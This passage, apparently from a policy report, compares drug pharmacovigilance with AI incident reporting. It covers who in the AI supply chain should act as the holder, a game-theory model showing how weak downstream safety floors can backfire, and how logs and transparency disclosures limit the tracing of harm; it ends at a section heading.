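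A holder can pay another company to do much of this work. Article 6 of Implementing Regulation 520/2012 leaves the holder with "full responsibility" only for the completeness and accuracy of the pharmacovigilance system master file. But a separate article makes it responsible for ensuring that an effective quality system covers the subcontracted tasks. The holder must also still meet the reporting deadlines, so it presumably couldn't excuse a missed deadline by blaming a subcontractor.

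*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) tightened these arrangements from February 2026. Each subcontract must describe the subcontractor's role and require the subcontractor to share safety data with the holder, accept the holder's audits and allow inspections by the authorities. The subcontractor needs the holder's written consent to pass the work on. The holder must audit the subcontractor, and the authorities may inspect it, even if the contract doesn't yet mention audits or inspections.

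These rules will stay in place for a while. A new EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it will not apply until December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

### How other companies pass reports to the holder

In the United States, these duties fall on the applicant, the company that holds the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval for the drug. The federal rule, 21 CFR 314.80 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*), sets deadlines that differ somewhat from the EU's.

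| | EU holder | US applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reactions | 15 days, even if the leaflet already mentions them | 15 days if the label does not mention them |
| Other reactions | 90 days for non-serious ones in the EU | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year |
| New information about a case | Must collect it and update the database | 15 days, for cases that had to be reported within 15 days |
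| If the company fails to report | Penalties set by each country | FDA may withdraw approval of the medicine |

A distributor named on an American drug label has the same 15-day reporting duty as the applicant. To avoid duplicate reports, it may instead send every serious report to the applicant within five days. The applicant then has its own 15 days, so a report could take 20 days to reach the FDA. The distributor must keep a dated record of what it sent. For vaccines and other biological medicines, the five-day option also covers companies that share the manufacturing, according to *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, an unofficial copy of the rules.

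Companies that develop or sell a medicine together usually set out the flow of safety reports in a contract, called a safety data exchange agreement or pharmacovigilance agreement. The contract needs to settle which partner enters a case in the database, because otherwise both may enter it and the same patient may be counted twice. EU guidance requires a contract when a marketing authorization holder subcontracts monitoring tasks or forms a partnership that affects its monitoring, even indirectly, according to *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023) by Medicines for Europe, which represents makers of generic drugs. The group sees no need for a separate agreement with a manufacturer that receives a report by accident, if procedures already provide for forwarding the report to the holder. Finland noted in comments to the Council of the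 EU that distributors often have such agreements too.

Doctors and patients have a much lighter role. EU countries must encourage them to report suspected reactions, and may require doctors and pharmacists to. They can report directly to the national authority, which enters the report in EudraVigilance within the same 15 or 90 days, and the holder can read it there. A company therefore can't keep a report from the regulator by ignoring its own inbox. However, doctors still fail to report many reactions.

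### From a clinic to a changed leaflet

Suppose a woman starts taking a new tablet for a fungal infection and comes to a clinic three weeks later with yellow skin. Blood tests show liver damage, which the tablet's leaflet doesn't list as a side effect. The doctor suspects the tablet but can't be sure, because the woman also takes two other medicines.

The doctor can report the case anyway, because a report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and the name of the medicine. If the doctor mentions the case to the distributor's sales representative rather than to the authority, the distributor forwards it to the holder under their agreement. The holder enters it in EudraVigilance within 15 days of learning of it, then asks the clinic for the test results and adds them to the report.

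One case proves little, but suppose ten similar reports arrive from other countries over the next few months. The holder and the authorities must both monitor the database. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) states that holders should also use data from the database when they evaluate a signal, meaning a possible new risk that deserves investigation. Once an authority has validated a signal that needs further analysis, regulators have 30 days to confirm it. The agency's safety committee then decides how urgent the signal is.

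If a national authority thinks that people with liver disease must stop taking the tablet soon, it can start an urgent EU procedure. The agency checks whether similar medicines have the same problem. Its safety committee has 60 days to make a recommendation, including the wording of any new warning and its place in the leaflet. For a medicine that national authorities licensed, their representatives then have 30 days to agree on a position and a timetable. The licence holder must apply to change the licence and submit the new leaflet by the dates in that timetable. A country that needs to act sooner may suspend the medicine at once, as long as it tells the other countries by the next working day.

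The deadlines in this example add up to 135 days (15 + 30 + 60 + 30), plus the time the holder needs to change the leaflet. The wait for the other ten reports has no deadline and could take much longer.

### Why supporters want to copy the design

In the drug system, the person who sees a harm doesn't have to explain it. American applicants must review any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", and a report is not an admission that the drug caused the event. Article 73 of the AI Act, by contrast, makes reporting depend on a likely causal link. Under a rule like the American one, a nurse could report that a patient deteriorated after the triage assistant had ranked the patient as able to wait. Neither the nurse nor the software firm would need to know whether the base model, the fine-tuning or the hospital's notes were at fault before passing the report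 on.

Having one answerable company also makes it harder for suppliers to blame each other while nobody acts. The software firm could hire a specialist to handle reports and pay the developer to keep logs for longer, but a regulator would still ask the firm why it had not corrected a fault. Drug law sets minimum terms for anyone who does monitoring work on the holder's behalf, whereas the AI Act leaves the software firm and the developer to agree on how much help the developer gives.

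The holder's figures on sales and exposure would also be useful, because a regulator that receives only incident reports can't calculate an error rate. If the triage assistant gives 200 wrong rankings in 4 million cases, its error rate is one in 20,000. If it gives 200 in 40,000 cases, the rate is one in 200, and the firm should probably switch it off. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls for better reporting of exposure to AI systems. It also suggests classing each type of harm by phase, from rare emergence to rapid expansion, so that regulators know where to tighten supervision.

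Drug regulators can also assess all medicines with the same active substance together, even if different companies hold the licences. AI regulators could do the same for products built on the same model. If every report named the base model, a regulator could notice that the triage assistant and an insurer's claims tool misread the same phrase, even if the hospital and the insurer did not know about each other.

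Reed and colleagues object that a single responsible company would be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The drug system partly answers this objection. The holder doesn't have to know everything but must arrange for others to inform it, and this duty is backed by audits and inspections. But a software firm with a dozen staff could hardly audit one of the largest AI developers. It would need a regulator to do the audit, or a law requiring developers to cooperate.

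A holder also has an interest in finding its product safe. Drug law deals with this by letting people report directly to the authorities, which analyse the same data themselves. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adapts pharmacovigilance to AI, would go further by giving continuous monitoring to evaluators with no financial ties to the companies that deploy the systems. The evaluators would escalate cases by severity instead of number, so one very serious case could trigger action. Their independence would make the evidence more credible, but they would still depend on companies for data and repairs.

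### Proposals to borrow from drug and device regulation

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) was an early attempt to apply FDA-style oversight to foundation models. The London institute interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature. It drew mainly on the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category, and less on drug safety reporting. It wanted regulators to approve foundation models before release, with a second approval for products in high-risk areas.

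The institute wanted developers and downstream companies to disclose incidents to one another after release, including near misses, and suggested that lawmakers could extend this to users such as doctors. An ombudsman would take complaints. The proposal therefore supports letting everyone report, but it gives the duty to act to several companies rather than one, because developers, downstream companies and hosts would all have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that caused harm.

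The institute argued for spreading the duties because a risk can arise at one point in the supply chain and spread at another. For example, a model may produce racial stereotypes because of its training data, the way the developer cleaned the data, or the requests that a product lets people make. The institute wanted rules for developers to cover risks common to many uses, and rules for downstream firms to cover risks specific to one setting. It thought that leaving risks entirely to downstream firms would be a mistake, because the risks may already have spread by the time they reach those firms.

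It also found that the FDA's incident reports capture fewer risks than the agency's reviews before sale and required monitoring afterwards. This weakens the case for copying only the reporting system. The company that holds a drug's approval can compare new reports with trial results and an approved list of known side effects, but a model developer may have neither for the use in question.

Regulation modelled on the FDA could also be expensive. The agency had about 18,000 staff in 2022, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that high approval costs could leave the market to large companies. The institute also noted that the FDA relies on industry for expertise, and that about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period.

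In *Lessons from the FDA model*, the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group in New York, described existing AI oversight as almost entirely dependent on punishing harm after underfunded regulators or journalists had found it. The institute took no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It emphasized the FDA's role in producing knowledge, since the FDA made drug companies invest in research and documentation. In AI, the institute argues, even identifying the companies involved is hard unless a regulator steps in. A public register of answerable companies would help with that, whatever duties came with it.

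Later proposals keep parts of the design. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, recommends mandatory reports of harm from developers and voluntary ones from users. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) would have the product's developer watch for changes in its performance and the hospital check that it is safe in daily clinical work. The paper warns that keeping the two organisations' data separate may limit what either can learn.

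This is also a serious difficulty for a single holder. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring after release draws on data about how others integrate and use the model, how people use the application, and what incidents and effects follow. In the triage case, each of the three firms has some of these data, and naming the software firm as the holder would not by itself give it the other two firms' data.

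### Which drug company each AI company resembles

To copy the drug system, lawmakers would have to decide which company becomes the holder, and their choice would depend on which roles in AI they treat as equivalent to those in the drug industry.

| AI company | Drug counterpart | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ingredient maker | The application provider is the holder; the developer forwards reports and helps with investigations under contract |
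| Developer | Originator, the company that first brought a drug to market | The developer is the holder for the model and monitors it across all its uses |
| Modifier | Generic maker | It shows that its version is equivalent to the original, then becomes the holder for that version |
| Modifier | Compounding pharmacy, which prepares medicines for particular patients | It has light duties as long as it serves few people |
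| Deployer | Prescriber | It uses professional judgement and reports suspected harm, but needs no monitoring system of its own |

Treating the developer as an ingredient maker suits the triage assistant fairly well, because the software firm chose the medical use and sells the product under its own name. Device regulation offers a precedent: according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA requires testing of every component in medical software. If a component is open-source software of unknown origin, the manufacturer must either isolate it from the critical parts or show that it is safe. The triage firm can't isolate the base model, because the model produces the ranking, so the firm would have to test the model.

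But the ingredient in a tablet stays the same after the tablet leaves the factory, whereas a developer that hosts its model can replace it overnight. The deployer's tests then describe a product that no longer exists, and a report of harm might concern a version the developer has already retired. American drug reports include the lot number, and an AI report would need the model version, the instructions and the date. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's oversight of AI devices highly, but most of the 1,250 or more devices the agency had authorised by early 2025 used fixed algorithms. It is still unclear whether the same approach works for adaptive and generative products.

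If the developer is instead the originator, it would have to monitor a product with no fixed indication (the condition a drug is approved to treat). Drug law allows for some unplanned use. Doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition that isn't on its label, and the EU system also collects reports of reactions to such use. But the label is still a starting point, and the American 15-day rule applies to serious reactions that it doesn't list. A general model has no comparable list of expected mistakes for every task, and its balance of benefits and risks depends on the use.

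The comparison with generic makers fails because a generic must match the original drug, while a firm usually fine-tunes a model to make it behave differently. The triage firm could show that its assistant still refuses dangerous requests, but not that it performs the same as the base model at triage, since the firm changed the model to do better. Williams and colleagues describe an aviation rule that fits more closely. A company that wants to add new wingtips to a certified aircraft must show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just that the new part works. The drug comparison also gives reason for caution, because an American generic maker generally can't add stronger warnings to its label on its own.

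A compounding pharmacy changes a medicine to suit a patient who can't take the standard version. This resembles fine-tuning, and it suggests lighter rules for a clinic that adapts a model for its own patients. But a pharmacy needs more ingredients and labour to supply another thousand patients, while a firm that modifies a model can supply another thousand hospitals by copying a file. A firm that qualified for light duties might therefore become a major supplier within days.

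A hospital treated as a prescriber would have lighter duties than the AI Act sets for deployers. The lighter role makes sense for a doctor, who has years of training and treats one patient at a time, but an employer that uses a hiring tool on 5,000 applicants may have no relevant training. Patients are also less able to report harm from software than from drugs. A tablet's name is on its packet, but a patient in an emergency department may not know that a model ranked them. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (2025) adds that adverse events are harder to link to AI tools that take notes for doctors.

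None of these comparisons deals well with open weights. A drug company knows roughly how much it has sold, while a developer that publishes its weights may not know who runs the model or how many people it affects. American rules for prescription drugs sold without FDA approval offer a partial answer. They give safety reporting duties to manufacturers, packers and distributors, and a packer or distributor can send its reports to the manufacturer, according to the eCFR. An AI law could make the company whose name is on the product its holder, whether or not anyone had approved the model inside. But a hospital that downloaded a model and built its own assistant would become a holder, with no supplier under contract to help it.

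The rule would also leave a gap in the triage case. As the holder, the software firm would receive the hospital's report and trace the misread phrase to the base model. Under drug law, a holder that finds a new risk in its active substance can warn doctors, restrict the medicine or withdraw it, and so can every other company that sells the substance. None of them can change how the substance acts in the body, whereas a developer can correct a hosted model for every product that uses it at once. Drug law has no existing duty for a supplier with that power, so lawmakers who copied the system would have to write one.

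## Whether a duty on one party weakens the other's effort

If the law made the software firm responsible for the whole triage assistant, the developer might spend less on its own testing, because it would know that the firm had to deal with dangerous faults before any hospital used the product. Economists call this free-riding. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares it to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their own checks.

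Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, studied this possibility with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. They found that a weak safety rule for the firm that adapts a model can leave the product less safe than no rule at all, while suitable rules for both that firm and the model's developer can make the product safer and both firms richer. These are proofs about what can happen under certain assumptions and don't measure the effect of any existing law.

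### The order of moves and the payoffs

The published paper deals with two qualities of a product, its performance and its safety. A 2025 preprint of the same title, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), also contains a simpler game about safety alone, which is easier to follow. Its players are a developer and a specialist, meaning a firm like the triage company that adapts the model for one field. They move in this order:

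1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer brings the model to a safety level β₀, which must meet its own floor.
3. The specialist sees that level and brings the finished product to β₁, which can't be lower than β₀ or the specialist's floor.
4. The product earns revenue of r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share δ and the specialist receives the rest.

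Either firm can refuse to take part, and then both earn nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

- Developer: U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of effort, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Each firm pays only for the safety it adds but earns revenue from all the safety in the finished product, so each has an incentive to free-ride on the other.

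Without any floors, the specialist adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. It therefore adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, however safe the model already is. By the same reasoning, the developer invests δr/2c₀.

### How a weak floor backfires

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Without rules, each firm adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

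The regulator now requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the product's current safety level of 0.50. The developer can then invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.49. The specialist receives 0.245 and spends 0.2401, which leaves it about 0.005, still better than leaving the market. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost. Final safety falls to 0.49 because the developer withdraws 0.25 and the specialist adds only 0.24.

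The developer couldn't have done this without the rule. If it had invested nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125.

A lower floor can reduce safety by much more than this small fall from 0.50 to 0.49. With these numbers, the formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces final safety, and that a floor just above 0.375 reduces it by a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by investing nothing than it would save, so it keeps investing as before.

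The table compares this case with other possible rules. The preprint analyzes the cases with no floors and with floors on both firms. The other rows apply its formulas with the revenue split fixed at one half.

| Floors | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
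| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The preprint's first theorem generalises the backfiring result. In the game about safety alone, whenever both firms receive some of the revenue, some safety floor on the specialist makes the product less safe. Such a floor lies below the level the product would have reached without regulation. The range of floors that backfire is wider, and the damage greater, when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, because the specialist must meet it.

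The preprint's own example of a floor of 0.49 is less dramatic, because the firms bargain over the revenue split after they learn of the rule. They choose the split that maximises their combined earnings, which gives the developer about 88% of the revenue. The developer then invests 0.245 and earns 0.37, while the specialist also adds 0.245 but earns nothing. Safety again falls to 0.49, but each firm has cut its effort by only 0.005, so this is hardly free-riding. The main effect is the loss of the specialist's earnings.

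Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 versions of the game with two qualities, using three bargaining rules. Some floors backfired under every rule. But these floors fell within a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly. A wider range of floors left both firms better off.

### Why the firms might welcome stricter rules

With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist, the product is twice as safe as without rules, and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Since both would gain, it may seem odd that they don't agree to invest this much on their own.

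The agreement can fail because the specialist moves last. Suppose the developer keeps its promise and invests 0.50. If the specialist adds the 0.50 it promised, it earns 0.25, but if it adds only its usual 0.25, it earns 0.3125. It therefore has a reason to break the agreement, which would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this and goes back to investing 0.25. A rule that binds both firms, which economists call a commitment device, lets each invest more without worrying that the other won't.

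The second theorem in the preprint generalizes this result. Whenever both firms receive some of the revenue, a regulator can make both better off by requiring each to put in slightly more effort than it would have chosen. Each firm would otherwise stop where a little more effort would only just pay for itself, so its own small increase barely changes its profit, and it benefits from the other firm's increase without paying for it.

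The firms benefit from floors only up to a point. With the same numbers, floors of 0.75 and 1.5 would leave each firm with 0.1875, which is what it earned without rules. Stricter floors would still make the product safer, but the firms would no longer have a reason to welcome them.

The published paper extends both results to products with two qualities, performance and safety. Rules can backfire whenever the firms would have invested in both qualities without them. For both firms to gain, the two qualities must also not reinforce each other too strongly. If making a product safer makes it much cheaper to improve its performance, the market may encourage enough joint investment without a commitment device.

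### Strict rules downstream and token rules upstream

A strict rule for the specialist alone doesn't backfire. With a floor of 1, the product's safety reaches 1, as it does with floors on both firms. The developer invests slightly more than it would without rules, because a specialist that had to do everything alone would lose money and leave the market. So the game supports a case against regulating uses weakly, but not against regulating them in general.

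The strict rule does divide the work badly. The specialist adds 0.71 to safety and earns nothing, while the developer earns 0.414. Together the firms spend about 0.59 to reach a level of safety that would cost 0.50 if they shared the work equally. In a real market, a small software firm that made no profit might soon close.

Adding a small duty for the developer may not prevent backfiring. Suppose the developer must reach 0.10 and the specialist 0.45. The developer does the minimum and earns 0.215, more than it earned without rules, and the product ends at 0.45. To rule out backfiring at every level of the specialist's floor in this example, a regulator must require the developer to invest at least 0.25, the amount it invested without rules. This requirement would cost the developer nothing compared with an unregulated market, but it would stop the developer from cutting its investment once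 the specialist was regulated.

Some uses of AI in Europe are close to the combination of a small duty upstream and a larger one downstream. A developer whose model doesn't pose systemic risk mostly has to provide documentation, while a firm that builds a high-risk product on the model will have to test, monitor and correct it. Whether the product rules are weak in the game's sense depends on how safe the products already are, and nobody has measured that for triage assistants.

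The use-based view can still include regulating developers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) recommends regulating particular uses while covering the whole chain of companies that contribute to the risk.

A floor on the developer alone never backfires in the game. It also doesn't weaken the specialist's effort, since the specialist adds 0.25 whether it receives a model with a safety level of 0.25 or 0.50. But this assumes that buyers pay as much for the tenth unit of safety as for the first. If they valued each further unit less, the specialist would probably add less to a safer model. The finished product would still be safer, though by less than the developer's extra effort.

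### If buyers don't pay for safety

In the game, firms invest in safety only because it brings in revenue. Neither firm's payoff includes harm to patients or compensation for it. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so no floor could make the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about a market in which firms would invest only in performance.

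This limits where a weak rule is likely to backfire. A hospital that tests several triage assistants before buying one gives developers a reason to invest in safety, and a weak rule could reduce that investment. An employer that chooses a hiring tool by price may give developers almost no such reason. Applicants are harmed by a bad tool but don't choose it, so in that case a weak rule for the tool's provider might be better than no rule.

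The game also represents safety as a single number, so the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out by spending more. In practice, one party's safety work can't always replace the other's. More clinical testing could reveal the misread phrase, but it wouldn't correct the base model.

Free-riding becomes harder when the specialist can't easily do the developer's work. If safety costs the specialist four times as much as before, and the other numbers stay the same, the product's safety reaches about 0.31 without rules. With a floor of 0.30 on the specialist, the developer can cut its investment from 0.25 to 0.11, but a deeper cut would make the specialist leave the market. If the specialist couldn't replace any of the developer's work, the developer couldn't shift any of it. The developer might still neglect faults that the specialist can't detect, since the specialist would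 sell the product without knowing about them.

The specialist in the game also can't make the model less safe, but in practice fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it for later research. The limitation matters most for the finding that rules on developers alone never backfire, which assumes that no specialist undoes the developer's safety work.

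### If firms can break the rule

In the game, every firm that stays in meets the minimum safety level set for it. Real firms may expect to get away with breaking a rule, and a regulator may find it hard to measure whether a product complies.

If the floor is again 0.49 and the developer has invested nothing, the specialist earns 0.005 by complying, but 0.0625 by ignoring the rule and adding its usual 0.25. A regulator that catches one offender in ten would need a fine of more than 0.576 to make compliance worthwhile, which is over twice the specialist's revenue from the product.

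A developer that expects weak enforcement has less reason to free-ride, because it shares the lost revenue if the specialist doesn't make up the difference. With these numbers, it gains from investing nothing only if it puts the chance that the specialist will comply at 52% or more. If it invests nothing and the specialist doesn't comply, the product's safety reaches only 0.25, half the level without any rule. Weak enforcement therefore makes the rule less likely to backfire, but the loss of safety could be much greater if it does.

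The specialist also needs to know that the developer has withdrawn. In the game, it sees the developer's exact level of safety before choosing its own. In practice, the triage firm might not learn that the developer had stopped testing new versions on medical notes unless the developer shared its test results, which the AI Act doesn't clearly require. The firm might then run the same tests as last year and believe it had done enough.

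### If the developer has many customers

The worked example has one developer and one specialist, but a large developer may have thousands of customers, and rules on uses cover only some of those customers. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the published game with three specialists. Putting the same weak floor on all of them makes all three products less safe. The game's formula for the developer's earnings can also show what happens when a rule covers only one field.

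Suppose the developer supplies the triage firm and a firm that makes an assistant for travel agents, both with the same costs and revenue as before. Without rules, the developer invests 0.50 because its work now brings in revenue from two products. Each product reaches 0.75. If a floor of 0.74 applies only to the triage assistant, the developer cuts its investment to 0.25. The triage assistant ends at 0.74, almost where it was, but the travel assistant falls to 0.50. Even a floor of 1 on the triage assistant would leave the travel assistant at about 0.54.

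In this example, a rule for hospitals would harm travellers. This harm is a more serious problem for the use-based view than the small loss of safety in the regulated product, because a regulator that looked only at hospitals wouldn't notice it.

The effect shrinks as the regulated field becomes a smaller part of the developer's business. If a developer had ten identical customers and one of them faced a floor just below the unregulated level, the developer would cut its investment by only a tenth. A developer that sells mostly to hospitals and banks would have more reason to free-ride on their suppliers than one whose customers mostly write marketing copy.

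Competition could also discourage free-riding. A triage firm with almost no profit has good reason to look for another developer, so a developer that cut its safety work might lose the customer. But if every developer expected the same response from its customers, the developers might all cut back together. Laufer and colleagues leave open how several competing developers or specialists would behave.

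Competition between developers can also create dangers. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, a working paper on the race towards artificial general intelligence considers policies that limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. The paper concerns competing developers, so it doesn't show how a developer would respond to a rule for its customers.

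### Reporting is not a safety floor

The floors in the game require a certain amount of investment before a product goes on sale, but many of the disputed duties work differently. A duty to report a patient's injury doesn't make the triage assistant safer by a fixed amount, and a hospital's report can't replace the developer's knowledge of how it trained the model. As Bastians and Herbosch point out, reporting duties help regulators learn of dangers in models they otherwise know little about. The game gives no reason to expect one firm's report to make another's unnecessary.

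Monitoring is more exposed to free-riding, because it takes continuing effort and one party can hope that another will do it. A developer might stop searching for failures in medical products if it knew every medical software firm had to search for them. Remediation falls in between. The software firm can sometimes work around a fault in the base model, which gives the developer a reason to wait, but the developer can't leave the firm to make a correction that only the developer can make.

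A duty to report might even reduce free-riding in later versions. If the triage firm told a regulator that several failures came from the same base model, the developer would find it harder to neglect its testing without being noticed. The game leaves this out because each firm moves only once and there are no reports.

Drug law makes it harder for one company to reduce its effort, because the marketing authorisation holder must audit the subcontractors that do its safety work. An equivalent rule for AI could make the software firm the main contact for hospitals and still require the developer to keep testing its model.

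### What to take from the game

The objection to weak downstream rules still holds after these tests, but in a narrower form. A rule that requires less safety than a product's makers already provide brings little benefit and may give the developer an excuse to cut back. This danger is greatest when buyers value safety, the specialist can replace the developer's work, the rule covers much of the developer's business, and the specialist is likely to comply. The objection is weak when several of these conditions are missing.

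The case for giving both firms duties is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If a product needs work from both firms and each benefits from the other's work, each has some reason to do too little. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's work on accidents supports the same conclusion, though for a different reason. But a regulator still has to decide how much to require of each firm, and it can't use the game to set a minimum standard for testing a language model on emergency notes.

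The claim that rules on both firms would make them richer is the least secure. It depends on buyers paying for the extra safety and on the regulator setting the minimum safety levels well. The game also leaves out the costs of inspectors, paperwork and mistakes, any of which could cancel the gain.

### Looking for free-riding in practice

Researchers could test this theory using the EU's high-risk duties, which from December 2027 will cover emergency triage, hiring and credit scoring but leave out many other tasks that firms use the same models for. They could ask each new base model the same questions, some about covered tasks and some about similar uncovered ones. If developers are free-riding, their models should start to improve more slowly on the covered tasks than on the others.

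Testing the base models directly would separate the developers' work from the improvements that software firms add. Overall progress would not show whether a developer had reduced its effort in one field, because a model can get better at everything while its developer neglects that field. The tests would need to start well before December 2027, since developers know the date and could change their plans in advance.

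A second test would be to measure the safety of finished products. In the game, safety falls only if the specialist does the bare minimum, so where a rule has backfired, products should cluster just above the legal standard. If most triage assistants comfortably exceeded the standard, the theory would not explain a decline in safety well. Researchers would also need to know how safe the products were before the rule to tell a weak standard from a strict one.

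The most direct evidence would be developers' records of the hours and money they spend on testing for each field. These would show whether a developer had cut its medical testing after the rules for medical products took effect, and whether its customers had increased theirs. Companies rarely publish such figures, so a regulator would probably have to ask for them.

State lawmakers in the US introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Comparing states could show how local software firms and employers respond to different rules, but it is unlikely to show whether a rule leads developers to test their models less. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so if a rule in one state led it to test less, the model would become less safe in all of them.

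## Who learns of harm, and whether the report reaches someone who can act

Before anyone can correct the triage assistant's misreading of the phrase, someone at the hospital must notice that a patient came to harm and recognise that the assistant may have contributed. Someone must then report this to a company or a regulator, and a person there must assess the report and decide what to do. If any of these steps fails, the software firm and the developer may carry on as before, whatever duties they have to repair faults.

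Researchers and inspectors have documented how drug companies, doctors and hospitals have failed at each of these steps. The evidence on AI is more limited, and much of it comes from news reports.

### What the logs record

Unlike a pill, software can record every use, so the nurse's note and the assistant's ranking can end up in a database without anyone filling in a form. But which company holds that record depends on how the software firm gets access to the model. If hospitals ran open-weight models on their own machines, the records would be split among many small hosts. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) warns that such records would be difficult to collect at scale.

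OpenAI keeps its ordinary logs for up to 30 days, and Amazon keeps its records for Claude Fable 5.2 for up to 30 days as well. If the hospital reviewed the patient's case six weeks later and asked for the original exchange, it could get it only if someone else had kept a copy.

| How the software firm reaches the model | Who holds the exchange at first | Can the developer read it? | After six weeks |
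|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interface, ordinary logging | OpenAI and perhaps the software firm | Yes | OpenAI's copy has probably gone |
| OpenAI's interface, zero data retention | The software firm, if it keeps records | No | Depends on the firm |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon and perhaps the software firm | No | Amazon's copy has probably gone |
| Open weights on the firm's own machines | The software firm, if it keeps records | No | Depends on the firm |

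Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, the hospital will have to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The hospital may therefore have the longest-lasting record, even though it is the party least able to work out why the model gave that answer.

A developer can use logs to confirm a suspected fault more easily than to discover one. Suppose again that a hundred hospitals send the assistant 4 million notes a year, and that 200 of them contain the misread phrase. With 30 days of logs, the developer would hold about 330,000 notes, including about 16 with the phrase. If the software firm told the developer the phrase, the developer could find all 16 within minutes and then search for it in other customers' requests. Without that tip, the developer would have no reason to search, because a wrong ranking looks much like a right one.

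Developers also study large numbers of conversations to learn how people use their models. Anthropic's Clio system sorts conversations with its model Claude into groups and has Claude label them, partly to discover uses that nobody predicted. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, note that this gives different information from complaints, because Clio covers every conversation in a batch, not just those someone found troubling. A study like this might show that nurses use a model to rank patients, but it wouldn't show which patients got worse.

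Automatic monitoring also misses problems in commercial AI services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though companies had strong commercial reasons to watch those services. Monitors would probably miss a larger share of wrong medical rankings, because these set off no error message.

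### What developers disclose about downstream use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the 2025 index had 55 new questions and stricter versions of some old ones. But some companies had also stopped disclosing some information. Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release and with what effects.

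Companies averaged 17.8 points on the index's 36 questions about what happens downstream, their best result in any of its three parts. But a developer can earn many of these points by publishing its own rules, such as which uses it forbids. Fewer of the questions cover facts that would help trace harm, including how much people use the model, which five outside products use it most, and what kinds of complaints users send in.

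Wan and colleagues also gave a developer the point in some cases if it said it lacked the information and named the company that had it. They had learned from developers that some answers would have to come from another firm. Their example is energy use, which only the cloud company may know. Similarly, when a developer's model reaches customers through a cloud host, only the host may know who uses it.

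The index measures what companies publish, so a developer may know more than its score suggests. A comparison by Sidhu and colleagues has the same limit, because it covers the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA mentioned any way to trace what happens downstream. NVIDIA puts watermarks in its models' outputs so that others can identify them, and Microsoft sells a tool that customers can use to monitor their own applications. A hospital's software supplier might find Microsoft's tool useful, but the developer would not learn from either measure that a patient had come to harm.

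### What 480 public incidents can show

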